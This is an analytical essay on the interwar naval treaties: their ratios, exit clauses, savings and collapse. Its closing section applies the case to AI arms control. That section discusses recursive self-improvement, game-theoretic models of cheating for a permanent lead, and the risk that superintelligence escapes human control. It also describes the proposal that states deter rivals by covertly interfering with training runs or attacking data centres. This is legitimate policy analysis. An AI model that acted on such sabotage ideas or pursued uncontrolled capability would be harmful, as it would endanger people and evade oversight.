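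The most damaging change was in what each side expected from an arms race. Maurer and Maurer argue that Japan's naval leaders abandoned Katō Tomosaburō's belief that Japan could not compete. They came to think that American wealth would matter little if American politicians would not spend it on ships. The Americans had left much of their treaty allowance unused, but that began to change in March 1934, when Congress authorised building up to the treaty limits. The new law gave Japan another reason to leave, because Japan had been comfortable with the 60 per cent ratio only while the Americans stayed well below their own limit.

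American and British leaders were also confident of winning a race, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and saw no cause for alarm when the talks failed. In 1922 the two weaker builders had both expected to lose one. In the repeated game, a government that believes a year of racing is worth more than a year of compliance loses nothing when the others respond, so neither closer monitoring nor a faster response can make compliance worthwhile. By 1934 the Japanese navy believed racing was worth more, so better verification would not have helped.

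### A second ratio, for Germany

While the Washington limits were running out, Britain agreed to a new ratio with Germany. The peace treaty of 1919 had restricted Germany to a small coastal fleet without submarines, and by 1935 Hitler was openly rearming. On 18 June 1935 Britain, without having consulted France or Italy, exchanged notes with Germany that fixed the German fleet permanently at 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's tonnage in each type of ship. But Germany could build submarines up to 45 per cent of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage, and up to 100 per cent if it judged that necessary and discussed it with Britain first.

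Limiting Germany to 35 per cent of British naval strength suited the British Admiralty because it left a margin for Japan. The limit was also well below the 58 per cent that Germany had reached by 1914. If the British fleet counts as 100, a German fleet of 35 and a Japanese fleet of 60 add up to 95, so Britain could just match both. With a Japanese fleet of 100, the total is 135. British ministers therefore had more reason than in 1922 to refuse Japan parity and to want Germany's share in writing.

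Germany understated the weight of its battleships but stayed within its share because it could not build fast enough to fill it. Its surface fleet was still below the 35 per cent limit when war began. In December 1938 it claimed the right to submarine parity, as the notes allowed. On 28 April 1939, four weeks after Britain had guaranteed Poland, Hitler renounced the whole agreement in a speech, although it had no exit clause.

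### The second London conference

The conference that Article XXIII required opened in London on 9 December 1935, about three weeks before the deadline. Japan again asked for a common upper limit, the other four again refused, and the Japanese delegation withdrew on 15 January 1936. The United States, France, Britain, several British dominions and India signed a treaty on 25 March. Italy, under League of Nations sanctions for invading Ethiopia, would not sign.

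The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 had no ratios and no ceilings on total tonnage. The treaty, reprinted in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, kept the 35,000-ton limit on each capital ship and cut the limit for aircraft carriers from 27,000 tons to 23,000. Until 1943 the parties could not build heavy cruisers, lighter cruisers above 8,000 tons, or capital ships of the ordinary type below 17,500 tons. These rules left a gap between the largest cruiser and the smallest battleship, presumably to stop designers from creating an intermediate type, as they had with the treaty cruiser.

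The exchange of information went much further than in 1922. Each government had to announce its building programme in the first four months of the year. At least four months before laying a keel, it also had to give fifteen particulars of the ship, including its engine power, speed, guns and torpedo tubes. Any important design change before the keel was laid restarted the four months. The list did not include armour, nobody could inspect the ships, and the other governments had to keep the information secret until the one that supplied it chose to publish. This part of the treaty did not require agreement on relative strength, which is probably why three governments could still accept it.

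Even without a cap on numbers, the limits on each ship saved money because governments did not have to pay to respond to a rival's larger design. But the limits would work only if countries outside the treaty also kept to them, and the drafters planned for those countries' absence in two ways.

### The 14-inch gun and the escalator

The new treaty reduced the largest gun allowed on a capital ship from 16 inches to 14, on condition that every party to the Washington treaty agreed to the same limit before the new treaty came into force, and by 1 April 1937 at the latest. If any party refused, the limit would return to 16 inches. Japan had just walked out of the negotiations, and its refusal alone was enough to restore the 16-inch limit for everyone.

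The deadline for Japan's answer caused more trouble than making the 14-inch gun limit conditional on it. Gun turrets take longer to make than any other part of a battleship, and Britain wanted new ships by 1940, so it had to order 14-inch guns in 1936, before it knew Japan's answer. Its *King George V* class kept them. The Americans had also planned for 14-inch guns, but they designed their *North Carolina* class to take either 14-inch or 16-inch guns and changed to 16 inches in the summer of 1937. A conditional limit disadvantages a party least if it can wait for the outcome or design for both possibilities.

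The other provision was an escalator clause. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship beyond the limits, any party could declare that it needed to exceed them too. It had to state exactly by how much, and why. The parties would then consult to keep the departures as small as possible, and after three months each was free to act. The 1930 clause had raised all three navies' totals in proportion. The 1936 treaty had no shares to preserve, so its clause only needed to cover how much larger a ship could be.

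On 31 March 1938, after Japan had declined to say what it was building, Britain and the United States gave notice under the escalator clause. On 30 June, at the end of the three-month notice period, Britain, the United States and France signed a protocol that raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons and kept the gun limit at 16 inches. Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being, and France said it would keep to 35,000 unless another continental European power went higher.

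The procedure worked as written and kept three future allies from having to guess at one another's plans. But as a response to Japan, whose actions triggered the procedure, the increase was late and too small. Japan had laid the keel of the *Yamato* in November 1937, nearly eight months before the new limit took effect, and the ship was about 40 per cent heavier than the limit allowed. An escalator can restore a balance only if governments know roughly what the outsider has built. Japan had left the reporting system along with the limits, so the parties had to choose a number without knowing what Japan was building.

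### What the notice gave the others

The four agreements dealt with exit in different ways.

| | Term | Way out | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | At least to the end of 1936 | Two years' notice, ending it for all | Japan gave notice in December 1934 |
| London, 1930 | To the end of 1936 | Escalator clause for smaller warships | Expired |
| Anglo-German, 1935 | Permanent | None | Germany renounced it in April 1939 |
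| London, 1936 | To the end of 1942 | Escalator clause; suspension in war | Lapsed when war began in 1939 |

The two years of notice ruled out a surprise. The London treaty had extended the building holiday to the day the notice expired, so until then no government could lay down a new capital ship, except for the few that France and Italy were still allowed. The British used the time to design ships and order guns, and laid the first two keels on 1 January 1937, the first day they legally could. Japan followed ten months later. For battleships, the notice let a well-prepared party start building as soon as the departing one, or sooner.

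The two-year notice period did not oblige the other powers to use the time. Franklin Roosevelt's administration at first answered Japan with restraint, which Maurer and Maurer say was meant to draw it back into negotiation, and did not begin building its first new battleship until October 1937. The notice period also gave Japan two years to design in secret. Its naval staff had asked for a ship with 18-inch guns in October 1934, the same month its delegates in London proposed abolishing battleships. The two years would have been more useful if the treaty had required the powers to report designs as well as the laying of keels. Even the fifteen particulars required by the 1936 London treaty might have revealed the *Yamato*, if Japan had been bound to report them honestly.

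The treaty's fixed term protected the other governments more than its notice requirement did. By July 1930 the Japanese navy had told the emperor that it wanted no extension of the London limits, but under Article XXIII the battleship ratio could not lapse before the end of 1936. If the treaty had allowed withdrawal on two years' notice from the start, the fleet faction could have pressed for withdrawal after Inukai's assassination in 1932, and Japan could have been free of the ratio by 1934. Hirohito and the moderate admirals might have resisted, but by then they were losing most of their disputes.

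### Could a clause have kept Japan in?

A ban on leaving would have been the simplest clause, but the Anglo-German agreement shows that it would have achieved little. That agreement was supposed to be permanent. Hitler ignored this, and Britain lost the warning that an orderly exit would have given it.

A higher share for Japan might have helped in 1922 or even in 1930. But after the Japanese navy rejected almost 70 per cent overall in 1930, it is hard to see what figure would have satisfied it. By 1934 it wanted parity, which the other powers would not grant. Britain also tried recasting the ratio as declared building programmes, which would have given Japan equal status without obliging anyone to build. In September 1934 Hirota had denied wanting equal numbers, and if he had been speaking for the navy, the offer should have been acceptable. The refusal, and the request for an 18-inch gun,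 suggest that the naval staff wanted the ships at least as much as the status.

Leaving the treaty did carry a penalty, though nobody had designed it as one. The freeze on Pacific bases lapsed with the rest of the treaty, so from 1937 the United States was free to fortify Guam, which by the distance rule would have hurt Japan more than the ratio ever had. The fleet faction accepted that risk, and its judgment proved right in February 1939, when the House of Representatives voted down money even for dredging Guam's harbour. A penalty that the other parties must fund deters only a government that expects them to fund it, and Japanese naval leaders no longer expected that.

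*Race to Pearl Harbor* (Pelz, 1974) dates the start of the race that ended in war to the failure of the second London conference. The Japanese naval staff papers that Asada used indicate that the outcome was settled earlier, between the summer of 1930 and the purge of 1933 and 1934. The officers who wanted to stay in the treaty needed help at home in those years, and the treaty's only scheduled occasion for giving it was a review in 1931. The 1930 conference had replaced that review, and the navy split at that conference.

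## What the treaty achieved and who gained from it

The Washington limits were in force for thirteen years, and Japan's exit does not settle whether they were worth having. Salmond thought their purpose was to save money, Hughes wanted to stop a naval arms race, and later critics have judged them by the war that began in 1941. A fair judgement has to consider how many ships the navies did not build, how much money governments saved, whether the navies' relative strength stayed at the agreed ratio, whether the treaty helped to avoid a war, and what position each party was in when the limits ended.

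### Ships and money

Maurer and Maurer write that the three largest powers agreed to scrap or cancel 66 capital ships, and Hoffman gives the same figure. That matches the total in Hughes's opening offer, not counting four British ships that had not been begun. The lists in the final treaty add up to 64, excluding twelve ships that existed only as plans.

Judged by the new ships that the navies gave up, the treaty did what Hughes wanted. These ships are a better guide than the ones scrapped, many of which were near the end of their lives anyway. In November 1921 the three governments had 33 new capital ships under construction or planned, not counting the *Mutsu*. They finished two of these as battleships, both American, and Britain built two smaller ships in place of its four. None of the three laid down another capital ship until 1937.

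The savings are harder to establish because all three governments were already cutting their spending. The British figures come from Hansard (1923), the Japanese figures from Hansard's *New Construction British Empire and Japan*, and the later American figure from the White House (1930).

| | What the figure covers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | Net navy budget | £83.4 million (1921–22) | £58.0 million (1923–24) | −30% |
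| United States | Navy spending | about $650 million (1920–21) | $313 million (1925–26) | −52% |
| Japan | Money voted for new warships | ¥273 million (1921–22) | ¥88 million (1924–25) | −68% |

Much of the fall in American spending was due to demobilisation. Army and navy spending together dropped from $2,581 million in 1921 to $680 million in 1923, according to Wallis's *Federal government expenditure, by major function*. That total includes the army, which the treaty did not limit.

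In Britain, Leo Amery, the navy minister, told parliament that the treaty restricted neither men nor money and that his economies went far beyond its terms. He had cut nearly 20,000 officers and men from the fleet and another 10,000 workers from the dockyards. Hansard's *New Construction* gives £5.9 million for new ships in 1921 and £6.1 million in 1923, so shipbuilding contributed nothing to the £25 million cut. The treaty saved Britain future spending. Amery estimated that replacing the battle fleet would soon have added £15 million to £20 million a year. He was defending the treaty and had reason to put that figure high, but it is plausible because the government had been preparing to build at least eight ships at about £10 million each. Some of the saving went into cruisers, and by 1927 parliament was voting £10 million a year for new ships.

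Japan's savings are the clearest. If it had kept voting money for new ships at the 1921–22 rate, it would have spent about ¥1.5 billion more over the next nine years than it did. The navy took almost a third of the national budget in 1921 and about 15 per cent in 1924–25, according to Hansard (1925). Not all of this reduction was due to the treaty, either. The earthquake that destroyed much of Tokyo in September 1923 would have limited naval spending in any case. *Japanese preliminary defence budget* (2022), a blog post based on Dutch naval papers, reports that the government had already cut the navy's next budget from ¥479 million to ¥394 million in November 1921. The finance minister said that this would not affect the eight-eight programme, but the Dutch naval staff did not believe him.

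### Relative strength

The ratio mattered most to Japan and the United States. The table gives Japanese strength as a share of American strength. The whole-fleet figures up to 1936 come from Hansard's *Naval Armaments*, and the last figure is the Japanese navy's own estimate, as historians report it.

| | Capital ships | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| November 1918 | – | 60% |
| 1922 | 60% | – |
| January 1930 | 57% | 67% |
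| End of 1936 | 60% | 63% if both had built to their limits |
| December 1941, before Pearl Harbor | 59% (10 ships to 17) | about 70% |

Japan's capital-ship strength stayed within three percentage points of 60 per cent of the American level for nineteen years, including five in which no limit applied. Its whole-fleet strength rose gradually relative to the American fleet and was well above the permitted 63 per cent by the end of 1936, because the United States had not built up to its limits. According to Hoffman, Japan then had more cruiser strength than the United States, and the two were equal in carriers, with about 80,000 tons each.

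Comparing types of ship gives the best evidence that the cap itself had an effect. In August 1914 Japan's battleship tonnage was 49 per cent of America's, and its cruiser tonnage was 86 per cent. By December 1929 the figures were 57 per cent for battleships, whose total tonnage the treaty capped, and 220 per cent for cruisers, whose total it did not cap. The same governments made both sets of decisions, with the same voters and treasuries. If the treaty had only recorded what they meant to do anyway, as Costlow argues in his first lesson, it is hard to see why the two ratios diverged so much. The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, since a navy that could not buy battleships had more money left for cruisers.

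Britain lost the most naval standing. Its fleet had 2.57 million tons in November 1918 against the Americans' 1.10 million, and by 1930 the two were almost level at 1.25 and 1.20 million. In 1923 Amery counted one ship above 30,000 tons among those Britain kept, against ten American and six Japanese. But Britain could not have kept its lead by refusing to sign, since it could no longer afford supremacy and an open race would probably have left it third. The treaty gave it parity with the United States, which it could afford. Maiolo (2014), in *Did the Royal Navy Decline between the Two World Wars?*, calls the story of British naval decline a myth and points to the Admiralty's efforts to hold back other navies.

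Italy gained less from its right to equality with France than it seemed to. In 1930 Italy's whole fleet had 63 per cent of the French tonnage.

### The American shortfall

Critics of the treaty usually focus on the American navy, which entered the 1940s smaller than it might have been. The table, based on *New Construction*, shows how much of each allowance the three navies were using in December 1929.

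| | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,850 of 525,000 tons (100%) | 76,286 of 135,000 tons (57%) |
| British Empire | 556,350 of 525,000 tons (106%) | 115,350 of 135,000 tons (85%) |
| Japan | 301,320 of 315,000 tons (96%) | 61,270 of 81,000 tons (76%) |

The United States had filled its battleship allowance but was 59,000 tons below its carrier allowance. It was also 127,000 tons behind Japan in cruisers, which had no total tonnage limit until 1930. The treaty's rules don't explain these gaps, since the United States could legally have closed them at any time in the 1920s.

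Between 1923 and 1932, Hoffman writes, Congress authorised only one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines, and prolonged the work on them. President Hoover requested no new ships, and the construction budgets for 1932 and 1933 were zero. Congress had been reluctant to fund the navy even before the treaty. It had rejected Wilson's second building programme in 1919 and voted less money for sailors than the existing fleet needed. The navy's own Naval Historical Center dates the fall in ship numbers to 1920 and 1921 and describes it as a readjustment to peacetime strength.

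The treaty may still have influenced Congress indirectly. The political scientist Robert Kaufman, whom Costlow cites, found that members hesitated to pay for ships that the next agreement might scrap. Costlow quotes a similar finding about Britain, where the hope of further limits made it awkward for the Admiralty to ask for carriers. The American record partly supports this. Congress authorised fifteen cruisers after the Geneva conference failed, and Hoover requested nothing after the London conference succeeded. But the Depression began between those two events and would have cut the navy's budget even without the London agreement. Columbia University's *The BNY in the Inter-War Era*, a history of the Brooklyn Navy Yard, names both the treaties and the Republican commitment to balanced budgets as causes of a small fleet. Balanced budgets look like much the larger cause, because they held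 down the types of ship that the treaty did not limit.

### Whether leaving paid

*AI Dialogue with China*, published in 2026 by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that the treaty reorganised naval competition "in a way that favored the party willing to defect". In its account, Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without restriction, while its former partners had planned their navies around limits that Japan no longer recognised.

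The chronology is wrong, since Japan remained bound until the end of 1936, when its notice also freed the other four governments. The keel dates show how each of the three large navies used that freedom.

| | Keel laid | Size | Largest guns | In service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *King George V*, British | 1 January 1937 | designed for 35,000 tons | 14 inches | late 1940 |
| *North Carolina*, American | 27 October 1937 | designed for 35,000 tons | 16 inches | April 1941 |
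| *Yamato*, Japanese | 4 November 1937 | more than 60,000 tons | 18.1 inches | December 1941 |

Japan, the party that left, started last. It was eight days behind the United States and ten months behind Britain.

R Street's argument is stronger on the size of the ships. The *Yamato* was far larger than its rivals, partly because Britain, the United States and France had limited themselves again in the 1936 London treaty, which Japan did not sign. The complaint that compliant parties restricted themselves fits that treaty, which had no ratio, much better than the Washington treaty. But the 1936 treaty was not the only constraint. After 1938 the United States could build battleships of up to 45,000 tons, and later it could have matched the *Yamato*, but it kept its battleships small enough to pass through the Panama Canal.

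The two giant ships were of little use to Japan. The *Yamato* shelled American escort carriers and destroyers off Samar, in the Philippines, in October 1944, contrary to Hoffman's claim that neither ship ever fired on an Allied warship. American aircraft sank both ships before the war ended.

Japan's real advantage was temporary and came from starting to build up its whole fleet earlier than the United States. Its fleet reached about 70 per cent of American strength in late 1941, the ratio its admirals had wanted since 1907. But they expected the ratio to fall to about 65 per cent in 1942, 50 in 1943 and 30 in 1944 as American yards finished the ships Congress had already ordered. If the treaty had stayed in force, Japan could have counted on 60 per cent in battleships. Leaving it made Japan relatively stronger for a few years but far weaker afterwards, roughly as Katō Tomosaburō had predicted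 in 1921.

### The war of 1941

No two signatories fought each other while the limits were in force. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, because none of the five governments was planning such a war in the 1920s. It also did not make Japan and the United States friendlier. Costlow points out that Japan's official defence policy reclassified the United States from a hypothetical enemy to an inevitable one at about the time of the conference. Japanese officers went on preparing for the war, but for fifteen years neither side had the ships or the bases to attack the other with much hope of success.

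The more serious charge is that the treaty made the later war more likely. Costlow quotes a paper prepared for Japanese leaders in September 1941, which warned that American naval power would surpass Japan's "after next autumn" and that if Japan waited, it would have to surrender to the United States and Britain without a fight. Costlow believes the Washington limits opened this window of opportunity and slow American and British rearmament kept it open.

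He is right about the slowness, but it is doubtful that the limits played the role he gives them. The American fleet had been short of cruisers, carriers and modern destroyers, and the treaty either set no total for these or allowed far more than Congress bought. The paper also shows that Japan was reacting to a gap that was about to close. Salmond had credited the fixed ratio with removing the temptation to strike early, but that temptation returned when one side began to build late and very fast.

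### Whether the pause stored up a surge

Some people fear the opposite of R Street's problem. They think a pause only postpones competition, so that designs, money and demand pile up and the parties later build faster than they would have without a pause. The naval case seems to fit, because the largest shipbuilding effort in history began a few years after the treaty expired.

Capital ship construction in the late 1930s does not suggest that the building holiday had stored up demand. From 1937 to 1939, British yards laid seven keels, American yards five and Japanese yards two, for a total of fourteen. The Washington treaty's replacement tables had scheduled thirteen for the same navies in those years. If the holiday had stored up demand, the three navies should also have begun the 26 ships that the 1930 London treaty cancelled, for a total of 39. By December 1941 they had begun only 22,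 although two of them were rearming in haste and Britain had been at war for two years.

One reason is that the pause had reduced the capacity to build warships, since skilled workers and heavy gun shops could not be kept idle for fifteen years. Beatty's warning about the yards came true, and in the late 1930s Britain had to order armour plate from Czechoslovakia for its new carriers.

Technology did advance, though less than the size of the *Yamato* suggests. Four of the eight ships that Japan had planned but not begun building in 1921 were to displace about 47,500 tons and carry 18-inch guns. The treaty delayed such ships for sixteen years, and Japanese designers then resumed roughly where they had stopped.

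The war makes the American figures very hard to interpret. Columbia University's *Naval Ship Production, 1929-1941* lists the work of the navy's own yards by fiscal year (July to June). Boston was working on six destroyers in each year from 1937 to 1939, then thirteen in 1940 and eighteen in 1941. Portsmouth went from seven submarines in 1939 to twelve in 1940 and fifteen in 1941. The limits on both types had lapsed at the end of 1936, but little changed until war broke out in Europe in September 1939. In July 1940, a month after France fell, Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 70 per cent, or 1.3 million tons, which is more than twice the tonnage of the fifteen ships under construction in 1921. Congress was responding to Germany and Japan, not to a backlog.

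A smaller part of the increase came from the pause. American yards began no battleship until the holiday was over, when the fleet's newest was fourteen years old, so the navy had to replace some ships. Britain also started preparing before the limits expired. Time magazine reported that in 1936 the British navy minister asked for $51.5 million on top of a budget of $345 million. The evidence supports little more than this 15 per cent increase in the treaty's last year, by a government that was also watching Hitler.

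### The historians' verdicts

Kaufman gives the harshest verdict in *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), arguing that the democracies disarmed themselves while Japan built. In a passage that Costlow quotes, he adds that American restraint may have tempted Japan's navy into an open race rather than inducing it to hold back. His building figures are sound, and Hoffman uses many of the same ones, but the two disagree over the cause. Hoffman sees the treaties as a symptom of a national mood that would have left the American navy underfunded anyway, and argues that they held back a Japanese programme that would otherwise have run further ahead. The gap in uncapped cruisers supports Hoffman's view.

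Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1994) argues that the Washington agreement worked because it came with a settlement of the political quarrels behind the naval race, and that later conferences failed because they treated the ships as a separate technical problem. The end of the Anglo-Japanese alliance and the freeze on bases are strong evidence for the first claim. The London treaty of 1930 is harder to reconcile with the second, since three governments agreed to limit every type of warship without any new political settlement. But within months that treaty had destroyed the moderates' influence in the Japanese navy, so it may support her argument.

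Maurer and Maurer stress how favourable the conditions of 1921 were, with all three governments under pressure at home to save money and the United States willing to lead. The Depression weakened American leadership and the liberal politics behind the treaty, and the limits collapsed as a result. Maurer and Maurer conclude that a government should first build up its own strength, so that rivals have a reason to negotiate. The 1930s only partly support this, since the American decision of March 1934 to build up to the treaty limits did not make Japan's navy more willing to bargain.

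Two of the lessons Costlow draws for present-day negotiators seem to conflict. His first is that treaties ratify earlier decisions, but another is that they restrain leaders who would otherwise have responded to a new threat. If the first were wholly true, the treaty could not be to blame for slow rearmament. The two can both be true if a treaty begins by recording a decision and then stays in force after the reasons for it are gone, which fairly describes American policy between 1931 and 1937.

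### Comparing with a world without the treaty

Each of these verdicts rests on a guess about what the navies would have done without the treaty. Hoffman estimates that Japan would have had 55 per cent of American capital-ship strength, which makes the American sacrifice look small. His figure assumes that both countries would have finished the ships they had begun, but elsewhere he argues that Congress would not have paid for the American ones. The tonnages in Hughes's offer show how much the estimate depends on that assumption.

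| What happens after 1921 without a treaty | Japanese capital-ship tonnage as a share of American |
|---|---|
| Both finish everything they have begun | 56% |
| Both stop at once, with the *Mutsu* complete | 68% |
| Japan finishes its ships and Congress stops | 103% |

The last row is not a forecast, because Japan's economy was shrinking and its navy minister doubted that he could build the fleet. The rows do show that the treaty's 60 per cent was a good bargain for the United States unless Congress would have paid for nearly the whole programme. They also show why both sides could think they had gained, since Katō feared the outcome in the first row and American politicians had reason to fear those in the other two.

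This kind of arithmetic works for tonnage and money because the building programmes were on paper and the yards' capacity was known. It cannot show whether Japan and the United States would have fought sooner, later or not at all, because the treaty changed who would make that decision as well as which ships they had. Katō Kanji's faction used its grievance over the treaty to take over the Japanese navy. An arms race without the treaty might have given the same officers a bigger fleet and no grievance, or it might have bankrupted Japan and discredited them.

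## Whether the case carries over to AI

Japan could accept 60 per cent of the American battle fleet partly because a navy that fell behind could catch up by building more ships, and a government that cheated would have had an unmatched ship for only a year or two. Some AI researchers and strategists think that a lead in AI could be permanent. If they are right, the argument that a cap on battleships was safe would need to be reworked before anyone applied it to AI.

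### How a lead could become permanent

People still direct most of the research that improves AI systems. Once the systems can do that work themselves, each improvement speeds up the next, and whoever starts first pulls further ahead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think this loop could within months or a few years produce superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence. They cite independent experts whose median estimates for when AI will be able to automate its own research range from 2028 to 2033.

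In a simple model, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and research speeds up in proportion to the efficiency of the algorithms. Whether progress accelerates depends on g, the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total amount of research doubles. Each doubling of research takes 2^(1 − g) times as long as the one before. If g is 1.5, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long, and progress accelerates. If g is 0.5, each takes about 41 per cent longer, and progress slows.

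*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) puts the American lead over China at around seven months. The table shows two countries on the same path, seven months apart, assuming the follower needs a year for its first doubling.

| | Leader's efficiency relative to the follower's, at the start | After 27 months |
|---|---|---|
| g = 1.5 | 1.75 | 8.0 |
| g = 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| g = 0.5 | 1.24 | 1.13 |

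Nobody has measured g with AI doing all the research, so the argument over winner-take-all is partly about which row is right. Sceptics favour the bottom row because researchers must test new algorithms on chips, and many good ideas arriving at once would have to wait for the same chips.

Even in the top row, the follower reaches every level seven months after the leader, and if efficiency has a ceiling, the follower eventually catches up. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses that time to stop the follower, by sabotage, threats or war. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building its own nuclear weapons.

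The evidence up to late 2026 shows that short leads in AI matter, but not that they last. Dodge and Hochberg give an example of each point in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). In April 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave selected defenders access first, which Dodge and Hochberg think only delayed the danger. They also think the makers of DeepSeek R1, a cheap Chinese model released in January 2025, almost certainly trained it on the outputs of Western models. If a follower can learn from the leader's products, the leader has to keep its best systems private to stay ahead, and then it earns nothing from them. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise another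 doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they argue that power comes from using a technology throughout an economy, which usually takes decades.

Governments will act on what they believe about whether AI is a decisive weapon, as they did with the battleship in 1922. The admirals had weaker grounds for their faith in the battleship than they knew, but that faith still determined what the treaty had to limit.

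### What becomes of mutual deterrence

Cold War governments could tolerate rough counts and occasional cheating because enough warheads would survive a first strike to punish the attacker. A country that loses an AI race has no equivalent, since its systems are by definition weaker. A large enough lead might also undo existing nuclear deterrence, for example by helping to find missile submarines or disable launch systems. Scher and colleagues list such capabilities among the ways AI could start a war, because a government that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to strike while it still has one, the same temptation Salmond described in 1922.

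But the United States and China have nuclear weapons, which none of the five naval powers had. As long as those weapons could survive an attack, a leader in AI could not safely take the steps against its rival that would make its lead permanent. China lived for decades with a nuclear arsenal far smaller than the American one because it could still retaliate, and it might tolerate a smaller share of AI capacity for the same reason. Whether AI is winner-take-all between these two countries therefore depends heavily on whether AI can prevent nuclear retaliation, and nobody has shown that it can.

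### The repeated game with a finishing line

In the repeated-game model of the 1922 treaty, the other parties can recover once they respond to cheating. A year of compliance is worth R, a year of undetected cheating T, and a year of racing P. The others take L years to respond, and δ is the weight on next year relative to this one. Suppose instead that a cheat can reach an irreversible lead in W years, and that this lead is worth V in each year afterwards, where V is greater than T.

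If L is shorter than W, the old condition still applies. If L is longer, cheating is worth

[T(1 − δ^W) + Vδ^W]/(1 − δ)

Both T and V are larger than R, so this is always more than the R/(1 − δ) that compliance brings. P no longer appears in the formula, so threatening to race afterwards makes no difference. In the old game, a government that cared about the distant future was the safest partner, but here it has the most to gain from a permanent lead. Compliance therefore requires the others to detect cheating and respond before the cheater can win.

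In practice nobody would know W. Suppose instead that a cheat has a probability q of winning despite the response. Compliance is then at least as good as cheating when

(T − R)(1 − δ^L) ≤ δ^L[R − qV − (1 − q)P]

With the earlier payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, δ = 0.9) and V = 10, the longest safe delay falls quickly as q rises.

| Probability that the cheat wins anyway | Longest delay at which compliance still pays |
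|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 years |
| 10% | 4.2 years |
| 20% | 11 months |
| Above 22% | None |

The last row is (R − P)/(V − P), or 2/9. Beyond that point, even an instant response would not deter cheating, because the prize outweighs everything the cheater could lose.

For battleships q was close to zero, since one hidden ship added only a few per cent to a fleet, and even Japan's lawful breakout after 1936 gave it only a temporary gain. With AI, the loop that Scher and colleagues describe might finish within months. A government that had to build a data centre before it could respond would lose much of that time. Finke reports that the fastest frontier facility so far took around four months to build, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one is twelve months. A government that already had enough chips could respond much sooner by moving them from other work to training. Its delay would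 mostly be the time it took to notice the breach and decide what to do.

The argument so far assumes that winning is worth having, which many supporters of a limit deny. Scher and colleagues think that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, and they report that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. Suppose a government values a permanent lead at 10 a year but sees a one-in-ten chance that it ends in a catastrophe worth −60 a year. The average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, exactly what compliance is worth, so even a government certain to win would gain nothing by breaking the limit. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" of a vastly superior intelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But President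 Donald Trump, quoted in the same report, called the technology "almost completely good".

A government that agrees with Wang has little reason to cheat, while one that agrees with Trump has strong reason to, and each would have to guess which view its rival held. Governments in 1922 did not have to guess whether their rivals feared their own battleships.

### Threatening sabotage

If matching a cheat's buildup would take too long, a government could instead damage the cheat's project. Wang himself had proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), when he ran the data company Scale AI. He wrote it with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival seeking sole dominance in AI would begin with espionage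 and covert interference in training runs. If that failed, it would turn to open cyberattacks on power stations or data centres, and finally to bombing. The three believe the great powers are already in this position, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage.

This is deterrence by denial, since the threat is to make the bid fail. In the reworked game, it lowers q directly, and the responder does not need time to build anything. It would also give the weaker party a means of enforcement, which Japan lacked in 1922.

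Several specialists doubted that the threat of sabotage would work as a deterrent. Three researchers at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, argued that the parallel with nuclear deterrence is weak. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack, but a government carrying out this threat would have to attack first, against a nuclear-armed country that had only trained a model. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objected that governments cannot see rivals' progress well enough, and that a breakthrough in algorithms might not show in the size of a data centre. David Abecassis, one of the MIRI treaty's drafters, wanted a much earlier trigger for sabotage that rivals could observe, because the start of automated research might be both invisible and too late.

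Defenders can answer that a threat does not need an exact trigger, since a government that is unsure what would provoke its rival to strike may act more cautiously. The naval record makes this less reassuring. Admiral John Fisher, who led the Royal Navy from 1904, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain should "Copenhagen" the German fleet, meaning seize or destroy it in harbour as Britain had done to the Danish fleet in 1807. German leaders feared such an attack. Tirpitz spoke of a "danger zone", the years in which his fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to resist it. He concluded that Germany should keep building through those years without provoking an attack.

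The threat of sabotage might be of some use without a treaty, but it would also make one harder to reach. Coe and Vaynman found that governments refuse inspections that would expose their weaknesses, and a register of data centres would also serve as a list of targets. The more seriously each side took the threat, the more it would want to disperse and bury the machines that inspectors need to count.

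### Battleships and AI systems compared

| | Battleships in 1922 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What an observer can count | Seventy named ships | Chips and large data centres; not algorithms |
| Time to build | About three years | 4 to 12 months for a data centre; less if the chips are already running |
| Improvement under a fixed cap | Limited, through costly rebuilding | Fast, through better algorithms and data |
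| Civilian use | None | Most of the use |
| Who owns them | Governments | Mainly private companies |
| Leading states | Three, with two behind | Two |
| Protection by distance | About a third of a fleet's strength lost between Hawaii and Japan | None for software; nuclear weapons may do a similar job |

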